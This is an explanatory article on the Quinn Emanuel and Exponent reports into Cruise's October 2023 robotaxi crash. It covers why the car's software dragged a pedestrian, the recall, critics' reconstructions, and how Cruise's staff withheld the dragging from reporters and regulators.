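# The Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports on Cruise's response to its October 2023 robotaxi crash

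## What happened on 2 October 2023, and how was the review set up?

On the night of 2 October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless taxis hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Within weeks, regulators accused the company of leaving the dragging out of its account of the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan examined what Cruise had told officials and reporters, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined why the car behaved as it did. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator on 25 January 2024, with large parts of Exponent's report blacked out.

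Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) gives the price as $1.1 billion. At the time of the crash, GM owned about 79 percent of GM Cruise Holdings, the company through which it held Cruise. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion of revenue by 2030.

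Three agencies had authority over the cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that let a company test or deploy vehicles with nobody at the wheel. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates paid passenger service. In August 2023, over strong objections from city officials, it approved fares for driverless Cruise rides across all of San Francisco at all hours (Liedtke, 2024, *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation*). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety nationally. The two state agencies' powers overlap, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), and Cruise dealt with each agency separately after the crash.

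### The crash and the suspension

At about 9:29 p.m. a woman stepped into a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light and a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the oncoming Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan Sentra hit her without braking. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her, stopped momentarily, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The Nissan's driver fled. Carrier Management (2024) reported that she was seriously hurt but survived. San Francisco police cited both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations and judged the driver "most at fault".

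The later dispute was about the car's second movement, which Cruise calls a pullover maneuver. Cruise briefed officials by video call on 3 October, and on 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. In its order on the testing permit, the DMV (2023) gave two reasons. First, the maneuver had increased the risk of further injury, which suggested that Cruise's cars might not respond safely after someone was hurt. Second, Cruise had not disclosed the maneuver. According to the DMV, the footage Cruise showed on 3 October ended at the first stop, nobody from Cruise mentioned any further movement, and the department learned of it from another agency. The DMV received the rest of the footage on 13 October. Cruise staff dispute the DMV's account of what footage was shown. They say they played the full video, a 45-second recording from nine cameras that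 includes the dragging.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), issued the same day, also covers the deployment permit and lists four legal grounds. One of the two additional grounds, that Cruise had "misrepresented" information about the safety of its technology, is blunter than anything in the testing order. Quinn Emanuel quoted only the two testing grounds when it set out the legal basis of the suspension. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver in the car.

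The order came with a list of things Cruise had to supply before the DMV would consider returning the permits, including a root cause analysis of the crash and a detailed explanation of why Cruise had not at first shared complete and unedited data. These two items closely match the work that Exponent and Quinn Emanuel, respectively, took on.

### Who commissioned the two reports

Quinn Emanuel's engagement began on 25 October, the day after the suspension. It became public on 3 November, when White (2023) reported in *Board of GM's Cruise reviewing regulatory response, technology* that Cruise's board had hired both Quinn Emanuel and Exponent. Later coverage was inconsistent about the companies' roles. Bloomberg's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Bid to Resume Rides* (2024) describes the law firm as "hired by GM and Cruise", while Welch described it as paid by Cruise, and Carrier Management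 attributed the Exponent analysis to GM.

The two firms' own statements are better evidence of who hired them. In its report's first footnote, Quinn Emanuel names Cruise LLC, GM Cruise Holdings LLC and General Motors Holdings LLC as its joint clients, and it addressed the report to the boards of all three. Exponent wrote that Cruise had retained it. So GM was a client of the law firm but, by Exponent's account, not of the engineering firm.

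GM was taking over Cruise while the review was going on. In mid-November Cruise (2023) announced that Craig Glidden, GM's head of legal affairs and a member of Cruise's board, would run its legal, communications and finance teams. By mid-December Glidden was co-president of Cruise alongside Mo Elshenawy, and Barra was chairing the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *General Motors Cruise Unit Loses Nine More Executives as Fallout Worsens*. Meanwhile, the executives whose conduct the lawyers were examining were leaving. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned in November. In December Cruise dismissed nine more people, including chief operating officer Gil West, chief legal officer Jeff Bleich and David Estrada, the senior vice president for government affairs, according to RTTNews' *GM's Robotaxi Unit Cruise Fires COO, Other Key Executives Amid Safety Probe* (2023).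 Prashanthi Raman, vice president of global government affairs, left too. Cruise's memo cited an "initial analysis" of its response to the crash. The final report was still six weeks away, but Quinn Emanuel had been giving the boards of Cruise and GM oral updates and recommendations throughout the review.

In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed to an awkward consequence of GM's double role. Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length, but none of GM's and almost none of the communication between the two companies. The firm wrote that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM". It also wrote, without naming anyone involved or citing a document, that Cruise mentioned the dragging in a later written report to NHTSA only at GM's urging. Smith is right that this is a gap, because readers cannot tell from the report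 what GM knew about Cruise's disclosures, or when.

### Scope, method and limits

The lawyers' main task was to establish the facts of Cruise's dealings with government. They were to determine whether Cruise had failed to tell the DMV about the pullover maneuver, as the suspension order alleged, and whether it had shown NHTSA a complete video or told the agency about the dragging. They were also to examine Cruise's contacts with the San Francisco police, fire and transit authorities and other officials. The review must have expanded after it began to include a ruling issued on 1 December. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to show cause why it should not be sanctioned for giving the commission incomplete information and making misleading public comments.

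Quinn Emanuel said it "also reviewed" Cruise's dealings with the press, explaining that Cruise's effort to correct early reports that falsely blamed its car for the first collision had shaped what the company told the government. Smith took this to mean that nobody had asked the firm to look at the press. But when Cruise announced the review in November 2023, it named the media as part of the assignment.

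The firm collected more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, several more than once, and drew on Exponent's analysis. The firm said Cruise gave it unlimited access to staff and records.

Quinn Emanuel disclosed several limits to its review. Because the review was internal, the firm interviewed no regulators or other public officials, so its account of each meeting relies mainly on the memories of Cruise employees and on documents written at the time. Where memories conflicted, the firm went by the weight of the evidence and relied on the documents. A forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV. Access logs showed which employees had opened Cruise's incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs from the scene. The firm left the safety of the cars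 to engineers. It was still reading documents when it delivered the report, and it said the report could change later.

Quinn Emanuel was also unable to interview some witnesses, including four contractors who had been at the crash scene. Layoffs were part of the reason. On 14 December Cruise announced that it was cutting 24 percent of its workforce, and some of the people the firm approached declined to talk once Cruise had laid them off. Others did not reply. In October Cruise had noted down accounts of that night from two members of the remote assistance team, which monitors the cars from a distance, but Quinn Emanuel learned about these two people only after the layoffs. One declined an interview and the other did not respond. The firm did not regard the missing interviews as essential, given its other evidence. That is probably fair for the briefings of 3 October, which other people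 conducted, but it is harder to accept for what Cruise knew on the night of the crash, since the missing witnesses included some of the people best placed to see the car move.

An investigation that a company commissions and pays for is most reliable about what people inside the company wrote and when. Cruise could hand over private messages that an outsider would have needed a subpoena to get, and their time stamps don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. Much of what the lawyers found in those messages is damaging to Cruise, which is a reason to believe it. For instance, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the first briefing.

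The review is much weaker on disputed conversations with outsiders, because a law firm cannot compel anyone to talk and Quinn Emanuel heard only one side. The lawyers could read the CPUC's version in sworn declarations from two of its staff, which the agency had attached to its December order, but they did not question them. A law firm also cannot clear anybody. Quinn Emanuel found only that the evidence "reviewed to date" did not establish that Cruise's people had sought to mislead regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* reported this as a finding that they had not intentionally done so, which is a stronger claim.

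The finding that intent was unproven was useful to Cruise, which by the day of publication was facing inquiries from the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The report is also harsh about Cruise's management, blaming "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. This harshness is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears, because most of the managers it criticises had already left, and their replacements, several of them from GM, had little reason to mind.

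Exponent's engineers inspected the car and met Cruise's engineers many times, but they relied on data that Cruise provided and could not guarantee that it was accurate or complete. Like Quinn Emanuel, they excluded Cruise's overall safety systems, culture and technology. Cruise's board had said in November that it planned to expand Exponent's work into a comprehensive safety review, but the report that Cruise published, dated 12 December, covers only the crash. Neither report assesses whether Cruise's cars were safe enough to be on the road.

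### Publication

The investigation report became public through the CPUC case. Cruise (2024) asked the commission on 5 January to send the dispute to mediation, offered $75,000 to settle it, and said it expected the investigation's findings to be public before a hearing set for 6 February. A week later, a CPUC judge refused mediation because Cruise was the only party and would in effect be negotiating with itself. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024) instead gave Cruise until 30 January to file a motion for approval of its settlement, with the investigation report attached. Cruise also had to bring someone with personal knowledge of the report to answer questions on 6 February. The judge also asked why the payment should not be $112,500. *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash* (Chiem, 2024) reported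 a settlement for that amount that June.

Quinn Emanuel presented its report to Cruise's board on 24 January. In a letter to the three regulators the next day, Glidden wrote that the board had decided "in full transparency" to give them the report and release it publicly. The board had less to decide than this suggests, because the judge had already ordered Cruise to file the report within the week and Cruise had told the commission that the findings would become public. The board did choose to publish five days before the deadline and to send the report directly to all three agencies.

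Press accounts give different lengths for the document because some count both reports and some only one. Quinn Emanuel's text is 105 pages long. SFist's *Cruise Offers Mea Culpa In Form of Third-Party Report on October 2* (2024) gives 195, which is the total with the cover, three pages of contents and Exponent's 86 pages. References to 200 pages round that total up.

Only the Exponent pages are redacted. Cruise said on the day of release that it had removed confidential business information. Smith criticized the redactions, noting that Cruise had blacked out even the number of cameras on the car. He thought that hiding more information reflected badly on a company in its position.

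Glidden's letter also dealt with attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep confidential exchanges with its lawyers from courts and investigators. Quinn Emanuel had marked its report as privileged, so Cruise had to waive that protection to publish it. Cruise also waived privilege over messages to and from its in-house lawyers between 2 October and 3 November 2023 that concerned the crash or Cruise's response to regulators. This covered Bleich's exchanges with Vogt and West, some of which the report quotes. The waiver did not cover privileged communications with Cruise's outside law firms, including Quinn Emanuel, or with its consultants or GM, so outsiders gained no right to see what the investigators and their clients had said to each other while the report was being prepared.

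## Why did the car drag the pedestrian, according to Exponent?

According to Exponent, the car dragged the pedestrian because its software recorded a frontal collision as a side collision. If the software had recorded the collision as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop, but Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side collision of the kind recorded.

Exponent's engineers analyzed the collision and the dragging separately. They went through the car's video and sensor data frame by frame, checked its maintenance records, and found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to either. Technicians had recalibrated one camera that morning, and tests confirmed that the recalibration had worked. Apart from an error in its map, the car seems to have behaved as Cruise designed it to.

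### From the Nissan's impact to the final stop

The car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, picked up the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before the car hit her. The software correctly classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her across the car's lane and into the Nissan's. By then, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's route, so it did not plan for the Nissan hitting her.

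Exponent's timings run from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Event | Speed of Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
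| +1.78 | First stop, lasting less than 0.1 seconds | 0 |
| +1.83 | The pullover maneuver begins, covering about 20 feet | up to 7.7 mph |
| +8.8 | Final stop | 0 |

Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software began to lose track of her. It last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead, but it slowed by only half a mile per hour before hitting her.

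Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had commanded the brakes at −0.78 seconds, just as she landed. The car commanded them about half a second later, after speeding up slightly. Exponent noted that braking at any point in that half second might have made this first impact less severe, but it did not calculate by how much.

### How a frontal collision led to a pullover

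When the car touches something, its collision detection system looks up where the software had estimated nearby objects to be just before contact. It uses those positions to decide whether the impact was at the front, rear or side. The impact location helps determine the collision's severity rating and what the car does next.

Just before impact, the pedestrian was lying face down in the lane, and the lidar sensors detected only one raised leg, bent out toward the adjacent lane. With so little to track, the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The collision detection system therefore recorded a side impact, rated it as less severe than a frontal one, and selected an "outermost lane stop", Cruise's term for the pullover maneuver.

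Even then, the car did not need to move. It had stopped in the outermost lane, with only a bike lane between it and the curb, which met the location requirement for a pullover. But the car's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on to find another. Exponent considered the false side-impact reading the root cause and the map error a contributing factor.

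Exponent ruled out the software's failure to recognize a person as the cause of the dragging. The collision detection system treats everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, even when it cannot identify the object. Classifying the woman as a pedestrian throughout would therefore not have changed the car's response if the software had still placed her at the car's side. If the software had correctly placed her in front of the car, the car would have made an emergency stop even without identifying her.

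The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and the traction control system reacted 3.8 seconds after impact. The left rear wheel's rotation also drifted out of step with the other three. At 5.8 seconds, this mismatch put the car into a "degraded state", a mode meant for malfunctions, which made it stop. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the collision until the car came to rest, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

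### Could a human driver have done better?

Exponent estimated how long a driver would take to notice a hazard and respond, added 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking, and compared the total with the time available. It put the reaction time for an unexpected hazard at night at 2.0 to 3.0 seconds, so a driver reacting to the Nissan's impact would have needed 3.1 to 4.2 seconds but had 2.9. Exponent used a faster reaction time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for a driver reacting to the pedestrian's landing, who would have needed 2.2 to 2.8 seconds but had 0.78. It concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

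A driver who reacted to the pedestrian's landing would still have been reacting when the car reached her. For a driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact, the comparison is closer than Exponent's totals suggest. A braking car takes longer to cover the same distance, so the driver did not have to finish braking within 2.9 seconds. By Exponent's figures, braking 0.78 seconds before the collision would have avoided it, even though stopping takes more than a second. By the same figures, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact within about 2.1 seconds would have stopped in time, and one who reacted within about 2.6 seconds would have started braking before the Cruise car did. Across most of Exponent's range, the car would still have hit her, though often at a lower speed. Exponent also thought that some drivers would not have noticed the Nissan's impact or seen it as a threat, for example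 because of glare or because a windshield pillar blocked their view.

Exponent's conclusion about the car itself is harder to accept. It wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. But the software would then have had about two seconds to start braking in time to avoid her.

When it dragged the pedestrian, the car did worse than an alert human driver would have, according to Exponent. The car waited about a twentieth of a second before driving on. Exponent wrote that such a driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

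### Koopman's reconstruction

Comparing reaction times leaves out how a careful driver behaves before an emergency begins. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point about later Waymo and Zoox crashes in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. The point also applies to Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman combined the timelines from the Exponent and Quinn Emanuel reports and found that the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian spent crossing its lane. The software had predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

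Koopman argues that this was inconsistent with California's rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. The rule as he quotes it requires a driver to slow down "or take any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian, so it is arguable whether the car violated it. Koopman calls it a potential violation. His safety point, that a slower car would have had more time to respond, holds regardless of the law. Exponent recorded the car's acceleration but did not list it as a contributing factor.

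He also faults the software for not recognizing that the Nissan was about to hit the pedestrian, and then for acting as if she had vanished once it lost track of her. Someone who has just been hit a few feet away is probably still nearby. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman thinks it quite foreseeable that a collision will throw a pedestrian into another lane, and that engineers should plan for it even if they can't predict exactly where the person will land. For instance, the car could have slowed down.

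Exponent asked why the system wrongly chose to pull over. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman raises the more basic question of whether the car should have been allowed to move at all after possibly hitting a person. The car asked remote assistance for guidance but set off without waiting for an answer, and it was already dragging the pedestrian when the remote staff connected. Koopman thinks a safety driver would probably have prevented the dragging, and that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A bystander called emergency services about two minutes after the crash, but Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did, although the remote staff knew that the car had hit someone.

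Koopman accuses Exponent of changing its standard of comparison to favor the car. He says Exponent treats the car as a highly capable robot when it speeds up toward a pedestrian based on a prediction, as an immature one when it fails to foresee the Nissan's collision, and as a human driver when it brakes late. This criticism is fair for Exponent's analysis of the first impact but less so for its analysis of the dragging, where Exponent said plainly that a human would have done better.

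The two accounts also differ on some facts. Exponent wrote that the degraded state triggered an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that Exponent also describes the car slowing gradually in that state. The timings support him, since the car took another three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph. He notes that without the wheel mismatch, the maneuver could have continued for up to 100 feet, a figure he takes from Quinn Emanuel. Koopman also says that the pedestrian was at least partly on the Cruise car's hood before it ran her over, relying on what remote staff reported seeing on a delayed video feed. Exponent's account that she was already on the ground is better supported because its engineers studied the recordings frame by frame.

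### What the Exponent report leaves out

Cruise blacked out most of the two sections on the software's behavior just before and just after the impact, including their titles. It also removed the table names in the section on how the car responds to collisions. Exponent reviewed Cruise's reasons for deciding where a car may pull over, but the redactions hide what it found. Koopman suspects that Cruise wanted its cars out of the way quickly because the city and the public had criticized them for blocking traffic. This is plausible, but the published text doesn't confirm it.

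The assignment also left gaps in Exponent's analysis. Exponent said it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software's design and performance. Its scope also excluded Cruise's wider safety systems, so Koopman could not tell whether the company had identified the danger of moving after a collision and accepted it, or had never considered it. That question matters more than the wrong map label for judging Cruise as a safety organization.

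Smith describes Exponent as a firm "known for working with defendants", and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light. Even so, the explanation of the dragging is credible, because it attributes the dragging to Cruise's own software and the details that remain visible are consistent with each other. The claim that the first collision was unavoidable deserves more suspicion, since it favors the client and is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking figures.

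### The recall and later assessments

Cruise gave the same basic explanation before Exponent finished. On 2 November 2023 it filed an *Equipment Recall Report* covering all 950 driverless systems that used the collision detection software. In the filing, Cruise said that a car might wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. After spending about three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

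That is rare for any one car, but it amounts to between one and ten such collisions per 100 million miles from a single defect. For comparison, Issues in Science and Technology's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026) puts all US road deaths at 1.1 per 100 million miles. The comparison shows why "rare" was a weak defense, though the two figures measure different harms and so don't establish that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

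The remedy was a software update. In the official version of the filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise wrote that a car with the update "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. It had already updated its test cars with safety drivers and promised to update the driverless fleet before putting it back on the road. The recall dealt only with what the car did after a collision, not with its acceleration toward the crosswalk or its late braking, and Cruise did not mention the map error. Cruise also wrote that the car had "braked aggressively", which is misleading because it slowed by only half a mile per hour before impact.

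Since 16 October 2023, NHTSA had been investigating the broader question of whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. In its *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved collisions, three of them with injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. NHTSA closed the investigation on 14 January 2025 without saying whether the cars had been cautious enough. It cited the recall and the fact that Cruise's software was no longer in use on public roads.

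Later research has not produced a new reconstruction. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) applied a method for auditing AI management to the crash and sorted the failures into perception, vehicle control, remote supervision and company governance. It relied on the same public record, including the Quinn Emanuel report and one of Koopman's papers, so its results do not independently confirm Exponent's. That record was enough to assess only 51 of the 159 audit questions.

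Zoox, another robotaxi company, has since had a related problem. In May 2025 an electric scooter rider hit a Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then began to move but stopped without touching the rider again, Carrier Management reported. Zoox issued a recall that month, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a fault that could make a stopped or very slow car start moving after it lost track of a person lying next to it, much like the fault Koopman had identified at Cruise.

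## What did Cruise know, and what did it tell the press and regulators?

Cruise's senior leaders knew by 6:25 on the morning of 3 October that the car had moved after the collision, more than three and a half hours before the company's first briefing. They chose not to correct what Cruise was telling reporters. In the briefings, staff relied on a video to reveal that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and did not mention it. Only the city's transport, police and fire officials asked about the dragging.

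### How the news spread inside Cruise

Cruise's people had some of the evidence about an hour after the crash. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos, and saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car had come to rest. Cruise had the contractor bring the phone in instead of posting the pictures on Slack, the company's messaging app, which the contractor thought was to protect the pedestrian's privacy. The pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m.

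Meanwhile Cruise had opened a virtual "war room" on a video call and a Slack channel. It first classed the crash as minor and brought in about 20 people. Two hours after the crash, it raised the rating to its most serious level and paged up to 200 more. Koopman found no explanation for the first rating, given that the remote assistance and on-scene teams both knew someone was badly hurt.

The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system alerted staff only after it had processed all of the car's data, more than four hours later. Before that alert, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, used data from the remote assistance center to work out that the car had stopped and then driven on for one to two car lengths. He wrote this at 3:45 a.m. in the war room channel, which had 77 members. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car as it drove on, and Wood said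 he believed so. Quinn Emanuel identified no other "Cruise employee" who had looked at this data by then. Koopman points out that this wording does not cover the remote assistance staff, who were contractors.

More than 100 people joined a crisis management meeting at 6:00, where Wood brought up the car's movement after an engineer prompted him. At 6:25 Gil West, the chief operating officer, messaged Vogt and five other senior leaders about how far the car had moved, but did not say that a person had been under it. Vogt replied by suggesting that Cruise simulate how one of its cars would have driven in the Nissan's place, which he thought could be "quite powerful". At 6:28 a link to the full video appeared in the war room channel. The senior leadership team met at 6:45, and attendees told Quinn Emanuel that the group discussed the dragging.

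The two meetings drew 109 individuals, plus staff in five conference rooms, but attending did not necessarily mean learning about the dragging. Raman, the vice president of global government affairs, was on the attendance list for the 6:00 meeting, but she said she did not know about the dragging when she briefed the mayor's office four hours later. Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he attended the DMV briefing without knowing about it and found out around noon. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the staff who met officials "knew or should have known", which does not establish who actually knew.

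### What reporters heard

Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. San Francisco's fire department added to the confusion by announcing that crews had found a woman pinned under a driverless car, without mentioning the other driver. Cruise knew the stories were wrong because, within minutes of the crash, it had a video of the Nissan hitting her. Raman wrote that night that the company was "under siege". Cruise later counted 165 pieces of coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, its biggest spike for any incident.

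Staff had several recordings to choose from by the next morning:

| Available to staff | Length | What it shows | How Cruise used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | 3 seconds | The collision | The car sent it to remote assistance |
| 9:32 p.m. | 14 seconds | The Nissan's impact and the Cruise car's, but not the dragging | Cruise gave it to police, who let the company take the car away instead of impounding it |
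| 10:04 p.m. | 21 seconds (media video) | A slowed version that ends before the Cruise car hits the pedestrian | Staff showed it to reporters |
| 1:06 a.m. | 4 seconds | Only the Nissan's impact, from one camera | Vogt had it cut; no evidence that regulators saw it |
| 3:21 a.m. | 12 seconds | The Nissan's impact and the pedestrian landing in front of the Cruise car | Wood made it for government affairs staff, who probably did not show it |
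| 6:28 a.m. | 45 seconds (full video) | The whole sequence, including the dragging | Staff played it, or tried to, in official briefings |

Employees told Quinn Emanuel that Vogt wanted to release only video of the Nissan's impact, to avoid showing the pedestrian's disturbing injuries, and that he insisted on approving every video and statement for the media. He and Aaron McLear, the vice president of communications, helped draft the press statement that Cruise issued at 12:53 a.m. Staff also prepared a talking point to give reporters on background, which said the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that the people drafting the statement and the talking point did not yet know about the dragging. The car had stopped, but for less than a tenth of a second, so the talking point was badly misleading even if literally true.

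After the 6:45 meeting, Cruise could no longer claim ignorance. The leadership team considered amending the statement and decided against it. According to one participant, the reasoning was that Cruise would lose credibility by editing a statement it had already agreed on. McLear wanted to avoid another round of news stories and later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Another employee said the leaders leaned against sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

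So staff kept showing the media video to outlets including CBS News and SFGate well into the afternoon. They also kept giving the "complete stop" line to others, including CNBC and ABC News, which published versions of it.

On 5 October a Forbes reporter told Cruise that Aaron Peskin, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, had said the car dragged the woman 20 feet. The reporter asked to see the video to check. Cruise did not answer, again because it feared more coverage, and stopped showing video to the media. Forbes published Peskin's account the next day, apparently the first public report of the dragging. The "complete stop" line stayed in Cruise's talking points for another week, until a communications employee asked a company lawyer about it and the lawyer replied, "I don't think we can say this." Cruise described the dragging publicly in a blog post on 24 October, minutes after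 the DMV announced the suspension.

Quinn Emanuel accepted that Cruise had good reason to correct the early stories, but concluded that its leaders focused on this to the exclusion of everything else. McLear's distinction between reporters and regulators has some merit, since a company can decline to talk to the press, but Cruise kept repeating to reporters a claim that its senior communications staff knew was wrong.

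### The briefings of 3 October

Cruise was quick to contact officials, leaving its first messages about three hours after the crash. These are the contacts that followed, as Quinn Emanuel reconstructed them:

| Time | Officials | Video | Did it work? | Was the dragging discussed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's transportation adviser | Full video, played twice | Connection problems | No. Raman said the adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about the dragging |
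| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Full video, tried two or three times | It froze and blacked out | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Full video, according to most of the Cruise staff present; the DMV disputes this | Connection problems, according to Cruise staff | No |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by phone | Cruise's caller says he offered the full video; the CPUC analyst says he did not | Not played | No |
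| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | Full video, played up to half a dozen times | Yes | Yes, after officials asked |

One passage in the report lists the mayor's office briefing at 9:05, but the timeline and findings both list it at 10:05. At 9:05, Wood was helping prepare for the NHTSA call.

For each briefing, Cruise planned to have someone summarize the crash, have Wood play the video, and then wait for questions. Employees described this approach by saying that the video "speaks for itself", and Cruise had briefed regulators this way before. Written summaries also left out the second movement, including the account of the crash that David Estrada, the head of government affairs, emailed to the DMV's director at 8:28 that morning.

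Cruise's NHTSA team clearly expected questions about the car's movement. According to notes of the preparatory meeting, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called it the "biggest issue candidly", and Wood had an answer ready on why it happened. Nobody on the call asked, and someone later marked that answer "[Not discussed]".

But NHTSA had in effect already asked in an email before the call. An official requested that Cruise cover how the car was controlled before and "following impact", and whether its systems or remote staff could tell that the pedestrian was trapped underneath. Quinn Emanuel quoted this email but did not mention it again in its findings, where it said that NHTSA's questions "never came". The email makes Cruise's silence harder to excuse than the findings suggest.

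Quinn Emanuel called Cruise's approach of playing a video and waiting for questions "fundamentally flawed". It argued that a company must tell regulators every important fact about a serious injury, and that playing a video alone does not fulfill that duty. Officials are unlikely to ask about something they do not know happened. The video kept failing, and according to at least two people on the NHTSA call, Wood paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Some DMV officials reportedly looked away in shock. The dragging was visible in only one of the nine camera views.

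The 3:30 meeting is the best evidence in favor of Cruise's plan, because it shows that the video could reveal what had happened if it played properly. At that meeting it did, and a city official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Staff said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video, and one of them compared the moment when the car set off again to a "jolt of lightning". But their surprise also shows how badly Cruise had prepared them. Colleagues who had briefed other agencies that morning had told them nothing about the second movement.

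Cruise also had time to correct the earlier briefings. At 12:05 and 12:40 p.m. its engineers showed managers a chart of the car's movements, but nobody called back the officials briefed that morning to explain those movements. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m., but its written report to the agency an hour later omitted the dragging. The CPUC received the video on 19 October, the deadline for Cruise to answer a formal request.

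### Why the response failed

Quinn Emanuel wrote that there was "no captain of the ship". No senior person made sure that the briefings were consistent and complete, which the firm thought was the responsibility of senior lawyers and government affairs staff. Bleich and Estrada skipped the preparatory meeting for the DMV even though they were about to see its director in person. Wood, an engineer working from home on a bad connection, was the only person at all four video briefings. Leaders never gathered the teams afterward to compare what officials had asked, which would have shown them that only one group of officials had raised the dragging.

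Cruise had a written playbook for major incidents, but one employee said the company abandoned it on the night of the crash as "too manually intensive". The war room that replaced it, with more than 200 people coming and going, was too large to manage the response. Vogt and West closed it on the evening of 3 October, less than 24 hours after the crash. Some employees asked for a smaller group to keep meeting, and Bleich supported the idea, but no such group was formed. Mathews (2024), who interviewed 11 former employees and contractors for a Fortune feature on the company's downfall, quotes one employee as saying people were "livid" about the closure.

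At the 12:40 meeting, the safety and engineering teams also asked whether Cruise should ground its cars until it had a fix. Vogt and West said the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". That was a strong conclusion to reach within 15 hours, because Cruise's cars had driven only a little over five million miles in total, too few to show that such an event was extremely rare. The collision rate Cruise later estimated for its recall gives Vogt some support, but he did not have that figure at the time. Koopman considers the decision not to ground the cars a failure and thinks a safety pause might have given Cruise more credibility with regulators. Quinn Emanuel recorded the decision without judging it. Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide only after the DMV's suspension.

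The firm also blamed Cruise's hostility toward regulators. For instance, when NHTSA said it would open an investigation, Cruise's team planned to question the agency's "motivations". Mathews independently supports this finding, citing two former employees who said senior leaders resisted working with San Francisco's police and regulators. Cruise had some real grievances, though. Mathews reports that the head of the city's transport agency had made inaccurate statements on a podcast about the data robotaxi companies shared, and that the podcast had to issue a correction.

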